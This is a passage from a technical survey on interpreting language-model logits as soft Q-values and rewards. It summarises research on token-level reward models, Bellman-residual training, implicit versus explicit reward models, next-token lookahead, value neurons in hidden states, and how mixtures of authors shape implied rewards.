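Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on right and wrong solutions to 33,000 maths problems and used it to choose among solutions sampled from three other language models. When they trained it with DPO, the chosen solutions were right 50.4% of the time on average. A version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling many continuations, reached 47.8% and needed more than 38 times as much computation. Further training on step labels did not help, although the labels were noisy.

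However, the best scorer became worse at writing its own solutions, with accuracy falling from 45.2% to 25.8%. The only training method that improved problem-solving, to 46.6%, produced the worst scorer. If the logits were accurate soft Q-values for correctness in every state, their softmax should solve problems well. A likely explanation is that the scores were accurate for the kinds of solution in the training data, but the model's own solutions drifted to text the labels didn't cover.

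Chen and colleagues avoid this conflict by training a separate scorer that never generates text. They start from the same soft Q identity but assume that the scorer's softmax has almost no entropy. This lets them drop the log-sum-exp and compare the average raw logits of the two responses. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position now changes the loss, so the comparisons train the level of the logits directly, and the connection with the optimal soft Q-function is only approximate.

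As the training signal for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, the scorer raised average accuracy on maths problems by 5.85 percentage points over a reward model that judges whole responses. On one set of school problems, training converged 12 times faster. Whole-response reward models sometimes identified the preferred response more accurately but still trained worse policies, so accuracy on comparisons is an imperfect guide to a reward's usefulness.

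### Training logits to satisfy the Bellman equation

When a program can check answers, developers have actual rewards and can train the logits as Q-values without preference comparisons. The direct method minimizes the square of each token's Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. But if all the reward arrives at the end, most of these errors contain no information about whether the answer was right.

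Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, add up the errors along a response before squaring. The intermediate values cancel, and their method, TBRM, minimises

(V(prompt) − R/β + Σ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)))²,

where V(prompt) is the log-sum-exp of the first token's logits, in units of β. This is step 4 of the DPO derivation turned into a loss. Yuan and colleagues point out that methods such as DPO in effect work with the difference between two of these sums, which removes V(prompt). TBRM keeps it, so it can learn from one response per prompt, and V(prompt) becomes a forecast of how well the model can do on that prompt. The levels of all later logits still cancel. The loss therefore trains the logits as Q-values only for the first token, and after that it trains only their differences.

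Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the optimal policy even when another policy generated the training responses, provided that those responses cover enough of what the model might generate and the network can represent the optimal Q-function. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

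| Model size | Before training | PPO, 1 response | TBRM, 1 response | GRPO, 4 responses | TBRM, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.8 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion | 25.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

TBRM improves accuracy over the other methods by only about one percentage point, but it has no separate value network and used a third less memory than PPO. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) builds on the same loss and adds a baseline computed from groups of responses.

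Clavier and colleagues identify another reason why token-by-token training fails. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and training should not change it. Yet without discounting, the squared error at each token before the last is β²(V_ref(s′) − V_ref(s))², where V_ref is the log-sum-exp of the reference model's logits. Ordinary next-token training does not make V_ref equal at successive states, so the error is positive, and reducing it can change the already optimal policy.

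Their method, ShiQ, measures values relative to the reference model, which is a form of reward shaping. It also adds up rewards from each token to the end, because a one-step loss passes information back only one token per update. Without discounting, the condition at every position t is

β(V(s_t) − V_ref(s_t)) = Σ (r − β log(π/π_ref)),

with the sum running from t to the end of the response. The left-hand side is the soft value of the reward still to come. Unlike TBRM, ShiQ imposes this condition throughout the response, so the rewards determine the per-state constants relative to the reference model. With enough data and a perfect fit, one could read from the logits how well a half-finished answer was going, which next-token training and DPO both leave undetermined.

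ShiQ can also use intermediate rewards. In a small grid world with a reward of 4 at an intermediate square and 3 at the goal, ShiQ found both, while DPO and another method that compares whole paths missed the intermediate one. All three succeeded when the full reward of 7 was at the goal. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, ShiQ earned higher rewards than DPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same as the other whole-path method. It did better than both on tasks requiring several rounds of tool calls, where it could use the position of each reward.

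These experiments measured the policies' rewards and how far the policies moved from the reference model. A more direct test of the Q-values would compare V − V_ref partway through a response with the eventual reward.

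## Tests of log-probability ratios as reward models

If the log-ratio of a DPO model, β log(π/π_ref), is a reward, it should predict which of two new responses people will prefer. The usual alternative is an explicit reward model, which has a separate output for the reward. When both start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons, any difference in accuracy comes from how the reward is computed.

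A language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Multiplying h by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token gives the logits. An explicit reward model replaces this matrix with a single row u and computes the reward u·h once, at the end of the response. An implicit reward model keeps the matrix and adds up the log-probability ratios of the response's tokens. Both are usually trained with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

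### Accuracy on new comparisons

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) ranked several DPO models among the 20 best open reward models. On test sets from older preference datasets, however, those DPO models scored only 48 to 56% (guessing gives 50%), while the explicit reward models in the top 20 scored 71 to 75%. The models had different training data, which could account for the gap.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) removed this difference by training both kinds of model on the same comparisons. On new comparisons from the training dataset, the explicit model won 52% of the time, nearly a tie. On other datasets it won over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. Lin and colleagues also used each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of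 DPO. The explicit reward led to a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, and the implicit reward to 11.1%.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained both kinds of reward model from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using either 2,000 chat comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset or 1,000 comparisons of maths solutions from RewardMATH. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the chat responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over the six models and three training runs.

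| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | The same, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | The same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | Maths from RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | Maths from RewardBench | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Code from RewardBench | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Maths | New maths from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
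| Maths | Maths from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths | Code from RewardBench | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| Maths | Chat comparisons | 48.7 | 47.5 |

The explicit models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed. Razin and colleagues think this also explains the gap on new chat comparisons, because those responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. When the subject changed, the implicit models often did as well or better, particularly on code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this advantage.

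Oddly, implicit models did much better on RewardBench's maths problems after training on chat than after training on maths, while explicit models did the opposite. These problems pair a human's correct solution with a language model's incorrect one, so a reward model can score well by recognising which solution a human wrote. The explicit models' 98.8% may therefore overstate how well they judge mathematics.

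### How one update changes other rewards

To explain the difference, Razin and colleagues work out how training on one comparison changes the reward of a response that isn't in that comparison. They assume that training changes only the last layer (the row u or the matrix), so hidden states stay fixed. Suppose people prefer the one-token answer "yes" to "no" for some prompt.

For the explicit model, a gradient step with learning rate η adds ηg(h_yes − h_no) to u, where g = σ(r(no) − r(yes)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong ranking. The reward of any other answer y then changes by

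ηg h_y · (h_yes − h_no).

It rises if the hidden state for y is more closely aligned with the one for "yes" than with the one for "no". The words in y affect it only through the hidden state, which tends to reflect meaning.

The implicit model's update takes more steps to follow:

1. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the difference between their implicit rewards is β times the difference between their logits, plus a constant from the reference model.
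2. The gradient step therefore raises the logit of "yes" by some amount d and lowers the logit of "no" by d. The matrix rows for all other tokens stay the same, and so do their logits.
3. The softmax renormalises the probabilities. This changes the log-probability of every other token by the same amount, approximately d(π(no) − π(yes)).

For example, let "yes" have probability 0.4 and "no" 0.3, with β = 1 and d = 0.1. For the explicit model, let the hidden states be (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.8, 0.6) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "nope", with ηg = 0.05. One step then has these effects:

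| Answer | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| no | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| certainly | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| nope | −0.08 | −0.01 |

The explicit model now gives "certainly" a higher reward than "nope", although neither word was in the comparison. The implicit model still gives them equal rewards, and more training on "yes" and "no" will not change that. Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token responses and fixed hidden states. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however well the hidden states capture meaning. The explicit model eventually correctly ranks every pair that the widest-margin separator of the training hidden states ranks correctly.

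In longer responses, every token of the new response interacts with every token of the training responses. The size of each interaction depends on how similar the hidden states are just before the two tokens. For a token a in the new response and a token b in the preferred one, the interaction also has the coefficient

1[a = b] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + overlap,

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the overlap is the sum over the vocabulary of the products of the two next-token probabilities. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it is often negative if each would have been likely in the other's place, as with synonyms. Training can thus lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response, and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

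### A test with paraphrases

Razin and colleagues checked this prediction on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred training responses all agreed (e.g. "A truthful reply is yes"), and the rejected ones all disagreed (e.g. "My judgement: no"). They trained four small language models on 80 prompts and tested them on 40 others. As in all their experiments, they updated every layer.

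Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly. With paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 2%.

The 2% accuracy is far worse than guessing, probably in part because of the choice of words. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreeing training responses and none of the agreeing ones. An implicit model can reduce its training loss by making "My" a less likely first word, which also lowers the reward for the agreeing paraphrases. The model is still relying on particular tokens, as Razin and colleagues describe, but few agreeing paraphrases would overlap so closely with the disagreeing responses. The 57.9% accuracy on paraphrased chat responses is a better guide to ordinary use.

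### Judging without being able to write

Other researchers had suggested a different cause. An implicit reward model also generates text, and training it to reward correct answers makes it more likely to write them. If writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, as in much of mathematics, the implicit model seems to have the harder task.

Razin and colleagues show that this argument fails, because the implicit reward depends on how much a probability has changed, and a very small probability can double and remain very small. Suppose we multiply the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β) and renormalise. Every correct answer then has a reward δ higher than every incorrect one, but the chance of writing a correct answer has grown by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With β = δ = 1, a chance of one in a billion becomes less than three in a billion.

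They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. After training on 1,000 networks of ten points, implicit models based on Pythia-1B distinguished valid from invalid routes in new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models. The implicit models produced no valid routes when asked to write them. A model can therefore judge answers well even when it has difficulty generating them, though this was only one synthetic task, and that difficulty may still contribute to poor judgment on others.

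The gap remained in two further checks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one, Razin and colleagues averaged the explicit model's hidden states over the whole response, to test whether the implicit model did worse because it uses intermediate states. In the other, they trained the implicit model without a reference model.

They also tested reward models that are asked whether a response is correct and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. After chat training, these models ranked 66.7% of the paraphrased comparisons correctly, close to the explicit models' 68.7%. Their reward also comes from next-token probabilities, so the implicit models' weakness seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

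### Evidence in favour of log-ratios

Implicit rewards do better than explicit reward models on some benchmarks. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) compared DPO models with explicit reward models from the same Tülu family, trained on the same preference datasets. The benchmark pairs correct responses with subtly wrong or inappropriate ones in chat, maths, code and safety, and varies length and formatting so that style does not indicate quality. The table shows average accuracy.

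| Preference data | Explicit | DPO log-ratio | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The log-ratio did best in all four cases. This may be compatible with Razin and colleagues' results, because half of the average comes from maths and code, where their chat-trained implicit reward models did well. The last column shows that the reference model matters when the judge is a DPO model that was trained with one. Razin and colleagues ran a different check, in which they left the reference model out of training as well.

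Results on *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark of varied preferences, are less favourable to log-probability ratios. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, while the explicit reward models InternLM2-7B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.9 and 64.7. The models were trained on different data, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

Yuan and colleagues also got good results when they used DPO log-ratios to choose among maths solutions. Their choices were right 50.4% of the time, compared with about 39% for random choice. Most of that gain was available before the DPO training, because choosing by the plain log-probabilities of the starting model was right 45.8% of the time. That model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been trained on preferences by its developers.

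### Training the ratio on unfinished answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, asked whether the log-ratio itself explained Razin and colleagues' findings. They trained reward models on one model's fixed-format solutions to maths and coding problems, then tested them on two tasks. The first was to choose among new maths solutions from the same model, and DPO log-ratios came within one percentage point of Q-RM, Chen and colleagues' separate token-level scorer. The second, ProcessBench, was to locate errors in solutions with a different format.

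DPO trains only the sum of the log-ratios over a finished response. Gao and colleagues instead take the average log-ratio per token up to each point in a solution and train it to predict whether the solution will end correctly. The table gives scores for locating errors, where higher is better.

| Base model | DPO log-ratio | Q-RM | Log-ratio trained at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
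| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The new training made the log-ratio at least as good as Q-RM on all four models. This supports Gao and colleagues' view that the log-ratio is not "intrinsically unsuitable" as a reward. However, they changed the loss in several ways at once and did not repeat the paraphrase tests.

Rafailov and colleagues' theorem is consistent with all of these results. It shows that every reward has an equivalent log-ratio, so for any explicit reward model that ranks paraphrases correctly, some language model's log-ratios give the same ranking. But the theorem does not determine which language model will result from training on a few thousand comparisons. Training updates a log-ratio through particular tokens and an explicit reward through hidden states, so two reward models that could represent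 the same preferences can learn different ones from the same data.

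## What next-token logits encode about the rest of the text

A pretrained language model learns from text, without rewards or preference comparisons. Blondel and colleagues show, using only the rules of probability, that its logits should depend on how the text can continue. They compare energy-based models with autoregressive models, the usual kind of language model. An energy-based model gives each complete response y a score R(y) and a probability proportional to exp(R(y)), while an autoregressive model predicts one token at a time. Every model of either kind has an exact counterpart of the other, even though only the energy-based model seems to score a response as a whole.

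### From sequence scores to logits

Suppose the score of a response is the sum of its token rewards r(s,a), with a temperature of 1 and no discount. The matching logits follow by working backwards from the last token:

1. Responses that differ only in the last token share all their earlier rewards, which cancel when we compare their probabilities. The logit of a last token is therefore just its own reward.
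2. The probability of a text that lacks only its last token is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible endings. Taking this sum multiplies the weight of the text by exp(V), where V is the log-sum-exp of the final rewards.
3. The token before the last one thus has the logit r(s,a) + V(s′), where s′ is the text after that token.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 back to the prompt gives Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′) for every token.

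Written out in full, V(s′) is the log of the sum, over all possible completions, of the exponential of each completion's remaining reward. This is the soft Bellman equation again, though no agent has maximised anything. Later text enters the equation because a token's probability is a sum over all the texts that continue from it.

In the earlier two-token model, with the reward given only at the end, the first token's logit is the soft value that follows it, which is log 0.6 for *a* and log 0.4 for *b*. The softmax of these logits gives back 0.6 and 0.4.

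The log-sum counts every continuation, not just the best one. A token with 1,000 possible completions that each score zero has a logit of 6.9, which is higher than the logit of 5 for a token with a single completion that scores 5. A high logit can therefore mean that a token has many ordinary continuations.

Conversely, we can use r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) to convert any autoregressive model into a sequence score, as long as responses have a maximum length.

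### Equal training minima and small errors

Fitting an energy-based model to data by maximum likelihood requires a sum over all possible responses. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000, that sum has 10^500 terms. Next-token training only requires a sum over the vocabulary at each position. Blondel and colleagues prove that both training losses have the same minimum if each model can represent any function. In principle, next-token training can therefore fit the data equally well, and the resulting model is much easier to sample from.

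They checked this with Transformers of 3,633 and 76,609 parameters on artificial languages small enough to list every sequence. One language had eight tokens and 4,096 sequences of length four, and the other had four tokens and 65,536 sequences of length eight. The energy-based network took the whole sequence as input at once, while the autoregressive network took only the earlier tokens. Both reached the same minimum, and their losses stayed close throughout training. The autoregressive logits also approached those computed from the trained energy-based model with the formula above.

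The logits matched less closely when the data put almost all the probability on one sequence. The probabilities still converged, but the logits did not, because very different logits can give nearly the same probabilities when one token dominates. Values read from logits may therefore be poorly determined for tokens that a model almost never chooses.

Developers may also start from a given score and train an autoregressive model to match it, as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does. If no logit is wrong by more than ε and responses have at most T tokens, Blondel and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the one defined by the score is at most 2Tε. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, that limit is 20, which would allow the distributions to differ enormously. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives a limit of Tε²/2,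 which is only 0.05 in this example.

The difficulty is making the errors small in every possible state. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that some Transformer can achieve any chosen accuracy, but its width must grow with the vocabulary. The theorem also does not show that training will find that Transformer.

### Lookahead without planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is short-sighted and causes planning failures. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible next-token predictor "inherently performs lookahead" through V. They therefore attribute the failures to imperfect optimisation or limited networks, which make the minimum of the loss hard to reach.

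This is a good defence of the training objective, but it specifies only what the logits should equal, and a network can produce those numbers in different ways. In the two-token model, someone could count the texts that open with *a*, find that they make up 60% of the data, and store log 0.6 in a table. That entry would be exactly the right soft Q-value, even though computing it involved no second tokens. The information about the future would come from the finished texts in the data, where each first token already appears with what followed it.

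A summary of the work for general readers states more carefully that a perfect predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". To distinguish planning from a stored frequency, we would have to change what can follow and see whether the earlier choice changes too, as in the example of banning *b* after *b*, where the table's choice would stay the same.

Good performance alone is also weak evidence of lookahead, even in a model built to use it. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) let a network attend to possible continuations before predicting the next token. The network outperformed ordinary Transformers with more parameters on several tasks, but for some of those tasks the improvement may have come from the extra computation rather than the content of the continuations.

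### When the right logits are too hard to compute

Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that the autoregressive network has the harder task, because its next-token logits must summarise every way of finishing an incomplete response, while a sequence scorer can check a finished one. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) points out that the chain rule splits every distribution into next-token probabilities but doesn't show how hard those probabilities are to sample from.

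*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of documents that state a large number m and then its two prime factors. A program can easily produce such a document by choosing two random primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. Scoring a finished document is also easy, since it takes only a multiplication and two primality tests. But an autoregressive model that has just written m must factor it to predict what comes next.

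If factoring is hard, the output distribution of every efficient autoregressive model is at least 0.99 away from the true distribution on long enough documents of this kind, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The model fails because the product comes before its prime factors. If the primes came first, the model could pick them and then multiply. A model that can write private notes before its answer could do the same, and Blondel and colleagues suggest studying how such reasoning increases what autoregressive models can represent.

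*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result about filtering an efficient autoregressive model's output to keep only the finished texts that pass an efficient test. The new sequence score is quick to compute, since it is the old log-probability for a text that passes and minus infinity for any other. But if P ≠ NP (the standard assumption that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find), then for some models and tests, no efficient autoregressive model can generate exactly the texts that pass. Such a model would have to compute at each token whether any acceptable ending remained.

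These are worst cases, and most text contains no hidden prime factors. But they show that a trained network does not necessarily contain the exact soft values just because those values exist. Realistic output does not prove that a network contains them either. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation* mentions long pseudorandom strings, which a program computes from a short random seed. Once enough of the string is visible, it practically determines the rest, so the correct next-token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. An efficient predictor that gave each bit a probability of one half would get nearly all of these probabilities wrong, yet no efficient test could distinguish its output from the real strings.

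### Why the log-sum of raw logits is not a value

The log-sum-exp of a network's logits need not equal the soft value of the text so far, even if its next-token probabilities are exact. Adding the same constant to every logit after a given text leaves the probabilities unchanged, so next-token training doesn't determine that constant. Two networks can make identical predictions while one has a log-sum-exp of 3 after a given text and the other has one of 30.

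Blondel and colleagues subtracted the average logit at each position before comparing the two networks, because the arbitrary constant in each position's logits would otherwise have distorted the comparison. The close agreement they found therefore applies to differences between tokens and does not show whether the raw log-sums were correct.

Several methods use raw logits anyway, and some work well. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) ranked scientific hypotheses better with raw logits than by prompting a language model to judge them. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses raw logits to detect false statements made by language models, but notes that logits "are not strictly equivalent to energy". It attributes their usefulness to how networks are initialised and regularised, which can leave regular patterns in numbers that the loss does not control.

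He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, measured one such pattern in language models that play games. They used the negative log-sum-exp of a frozen model's logits as a measure of uncertainty. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they averaged this measure over the tokens that specified moves and compared it with how much the reward varied between attempts at the same puzzle. The rank correlation was 0.54 for these tokens but close to zero for reasoning tokens, which made up 96% of the output.

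The correlation shows that raw log-sums can carry information about the variability of future reward, but a soft value should predict the level of that reward. He et al. gave more weight in training to tokens with high uncertainty. With PPO, a model with half a billion parameters improved its success rate at Sudoku from 16.2% to 81.4%. The method also reduced the weight on all reasoning tokens, which doesn't require logits, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the log-sum.

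The log-sum is meaningful only if the training loss depends on it. Wulfmeier and colleagues create this dependence by adding a penalty to fine-tuning that compares the logits at neighbouring positions. Clavier and colleagues use actual rewards to set the log-sum relative to that of a reference model. Both approaches push the log-sum towards a soft value.

*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* uses the same freedom for a different purpose. Its second model gives a text and its next token the probability

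q(text so far) exp(logit) / Z,

where q is the ordinary next-token model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding up over the next token shows that the text so far has the probability q(text so far) exp(V) / Z. If this is to match the real data, V must equal, up to one overall constant,

log(true probability of the text so far / q(text so far)).

V therefore corrects the model's errors about text it has already seen. If q is exact, as in the two-token model, V must be the same after *a* and after *b*, even though the soft values of those states are −0.51 and −0.92 when the reward comes at the end. The method improved language modelling and translation, so the free constant can be useful without being a reinforcement-learning value.

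### Soft value and the chance of success

Even the correct soft value may not tell us whether a response is going well. When a response's only reward is its log-probability, given at the end, the soft value of the text so far is

V(s) = log Σ p(response) = log p(text so far),

where the sum covers all responses that begin with this text. The sum over possible futures is thus just the log-probability of the past. A bland opening has a high soft value and an unusual one has a low soft value, whatever the quality of the answers they lead to.

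Suppose *ba* is the only correct response in the two-token model. The chance of success is zero after *a* and 0.9 after *b*, yet the soft value is higher after *a*. We can include the chance of success in the soft value by giving every incorrect response a reward of minus infinity, which adds log P(success) to V(s). But this requires knowing which responses are correct, and the next-token probabilities do not contain that information.

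### Predictions of success in hidden states

The network may still compute a forecast of success somewhere before the logits. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for one in the network's hidden states. They cite the soft Q interpretation as a reason to expect a policy to contain information about value.

They first trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict from a hidden state whether the model would succeed. They ranked the entries of the hidden state by the total size of the probe's weights on each one, then removed the lowest-ranked entries from the probe's input. The probe's accuracy hardly changed as they removed up to 99% of the entries. They call the remaining entries value neurons, by analogy with the brain, though each is just a single coordinate of the hidden state.

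Predictions made before the model starts to answer are only modestly accurate. Xu and colleagues measured them with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons averaged 0.67, the log-probability of the most likely first token averaged 0.48, and the model's stated confidence averaged 0.52.

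However, question length alone gave an average AUC of 0.62, and it beat the value neurons on both sets of questions for the smallest model. Much of the forecast may reflect how hard a question looks. The averages for value neurons also use the best-performing number of neurons, which slightly inflates them. At the end of a response, where the hidden state can reflect the whole solution, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

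Xu and colleagues next tested whether the model uses these neurons. Setting 1% of the entries in a single layer to zero reduced accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. The table gives results for the second layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, including four controls that disable other unusually large or influential parts of the network.

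| Part disabled | MATH500 | GSM8K (school maths) | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Massive activations | 76.0 | 91.6 | 83.0 |
| Super weights | 74.6 | 91.2 | 80.4 |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Attention sink | 73.2 | 93.0 | 81.6 |
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |

The value neurons clearly matter for solving problems, but it is less clear that this is because they represent value, since removing anything essential to reasoning would also lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary and mention large activations and the stability of the probe as possible confounds. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results. A more specific test would be to raise or lower the forecast without disabling the neurons, and check whether the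 model's behaviour changes as expected for a forecast of success.

To see how the forecast changes during a solution, they also estimated the chance of success after each paragraph by sampling continuations, and trained a second probe to predict the change from one paragraph to the next. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes averaged only 0.28 across layers in one model, but the probe was still useful for search. At each paragraph break, the model wrote four candidate continuations and the probe chose one. The table compares this with other ways of choosing.

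| Method of choosing | MATH500, average of three models | GSM8K, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.1 | 90.7 |
| Log-ratio of trained to base model | 63.5 | 92.8 |
| Probe trained on MATH500 | 72.3 | 94.4 |

The log-ratio is the reward that the soft Q interpretation suggests, and on MATH500 it did worse than random choice. The MATH500 comparison favours the probe, because Xu and colleagues trained it on graded answers to problems from the same benchmark. On GSM8K, which the probe was not trained on, the log-ratio beat random choice and the probe's lead over it shrank to 1.6 percentage points.

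Some of the value neurons seem to exist before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B with two versions that other developers had trained further to solve problems with checkable answers. They took the top 1% of neurons in each model and measured the overlap between two models as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The pretrained model's overlap with each of the others was 28 to 29%, compared with 0.5% for random sets of the same size.

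## Whose values a pretrained model's logits describe

A soft Q-function adds up the reward of a particular agent. In the robot experiments with IQ-Learn, that agent was a single trained expert. A pretrained language model learns from novels, forum arguments, contracts and computer logs, whose authors had conflicting aims, so it is not obvious which agent's values its logits would describe.

### Two authors and one model

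Suppose two authors wrote equal shares of the training text, using only the letters *x* and *y*. The first chose *x* with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, both independently of the earlier letters. At α = 1, the first author's reward for *x* exceeds the reward for *y* by log 9, or 2.20, and the second author has the opposite preference.

At the start of a text, the two authors are equally likely to be writing, so a perfect next-token predictor gives *x* a probability of 0.5. If the first letter is *x*, the probability that the first author is writing rises to 0.9, and the probability of another *x* becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

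| Text so far | Chance that the first author is writing | Probability of *x* next | Logit of *x* minus logit of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| *x* | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| *y* | 0.10 | 0.18 | −1.52 |
| *xy* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| *xx* | 0.988 | 0.890 | 2.09 |
| *xxx* | 0.999 | 0.899 | 2.19 |

If we read the model as one agent, it is indifferent between *x* and *y* at first, then prefers to repeat the letter it chose. Among two-letter texts, *xx* and *yy* each have probability 0.41, while *xy* and *yx* each have 0.09, so the implied reward is 1.52 higher for a matching pair than for a mixed one. Neither author cares about matching, since the first prefers *xx* to *xy* by 2.20 and *xy* to *yy* by another 2.20.

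A reward for repetition produces exactly this policy, by the theorem about full-support policies. But the preference for repetition comes from uncertainty about who is writing.

### Mixtures and averages

The same thing happens with any number of soft-optimal authors. Let author i write a share w_i of the texts and have total reward R_i, with soft value V_i at the start. The probability of a text y is then Σ w_i exp((R_i(y) − V_i)/α), and the reward that we would read from the model is, up to a constant,

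α log Σ w_i exp((R_i(y) − V_i)/α).

This is a log-sum-exp over authors, which behaves like a soft maximum. A text scores well if one common kind of author would readily write it, however much the others would dislike it. An agent with the authors' average reward, Σ w_i R_i(y), would instead write each text with probability proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the authors' probabilities for it. In the example, the two authors' preferences cancel in the average, so that agent would write all four two-letter texts equally often.

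The theorems in *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assume that the expert is a single soft-optimal agent with one true reward.

Calling the owner a fictitious average author is misleading even for a single choice. *Transcendence* (2024) describes two experts who each usually make a different bad move and sometimes make the same good one. Suppose the first expert plays left, middle and right with probabilities 0.54, 0.45 and 0.01, and the second with probabilities 0.01, 0.45 and 0.54. Middle is the mixture's most likely move, at 45%, although each expert plays another move more often. An agent whose reward was the average of theirs would play middle 75% of the time.

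The average reward also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we double both the first author's rewards and temperature, neither author's behaviour changes, but the average of their rewards, which was equal for the two letters, becomes 1.10 higher for *x*. Behaviour alone therefore does not determine how to weigh one author's preferences against another's.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that a language model is trained to mimic a group of people whose makeup depends on the subject. Lawyers write more of the text about law, for instance, so the model's answers about law reflect lawyers more than the general population. In their experiments, simulated experts with many false beliefs wrote paragraphs about fictional facts. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly when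 it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

Lowering the temperature of a single soft-optimal agent reveals what the agent values most. Here, lowering the temperature had an effect similar to taking a majority vote among the experts, which worked because their errors were independent. So the model's most likely answer can be better than any one author's, and it need not be what an average author would write.

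### An author inferred from the text

In the table, the gap between the logits after *xxx* is 2.19, almost the same as the first author's 2.20. So with enough context, the logits can describe one author's values.

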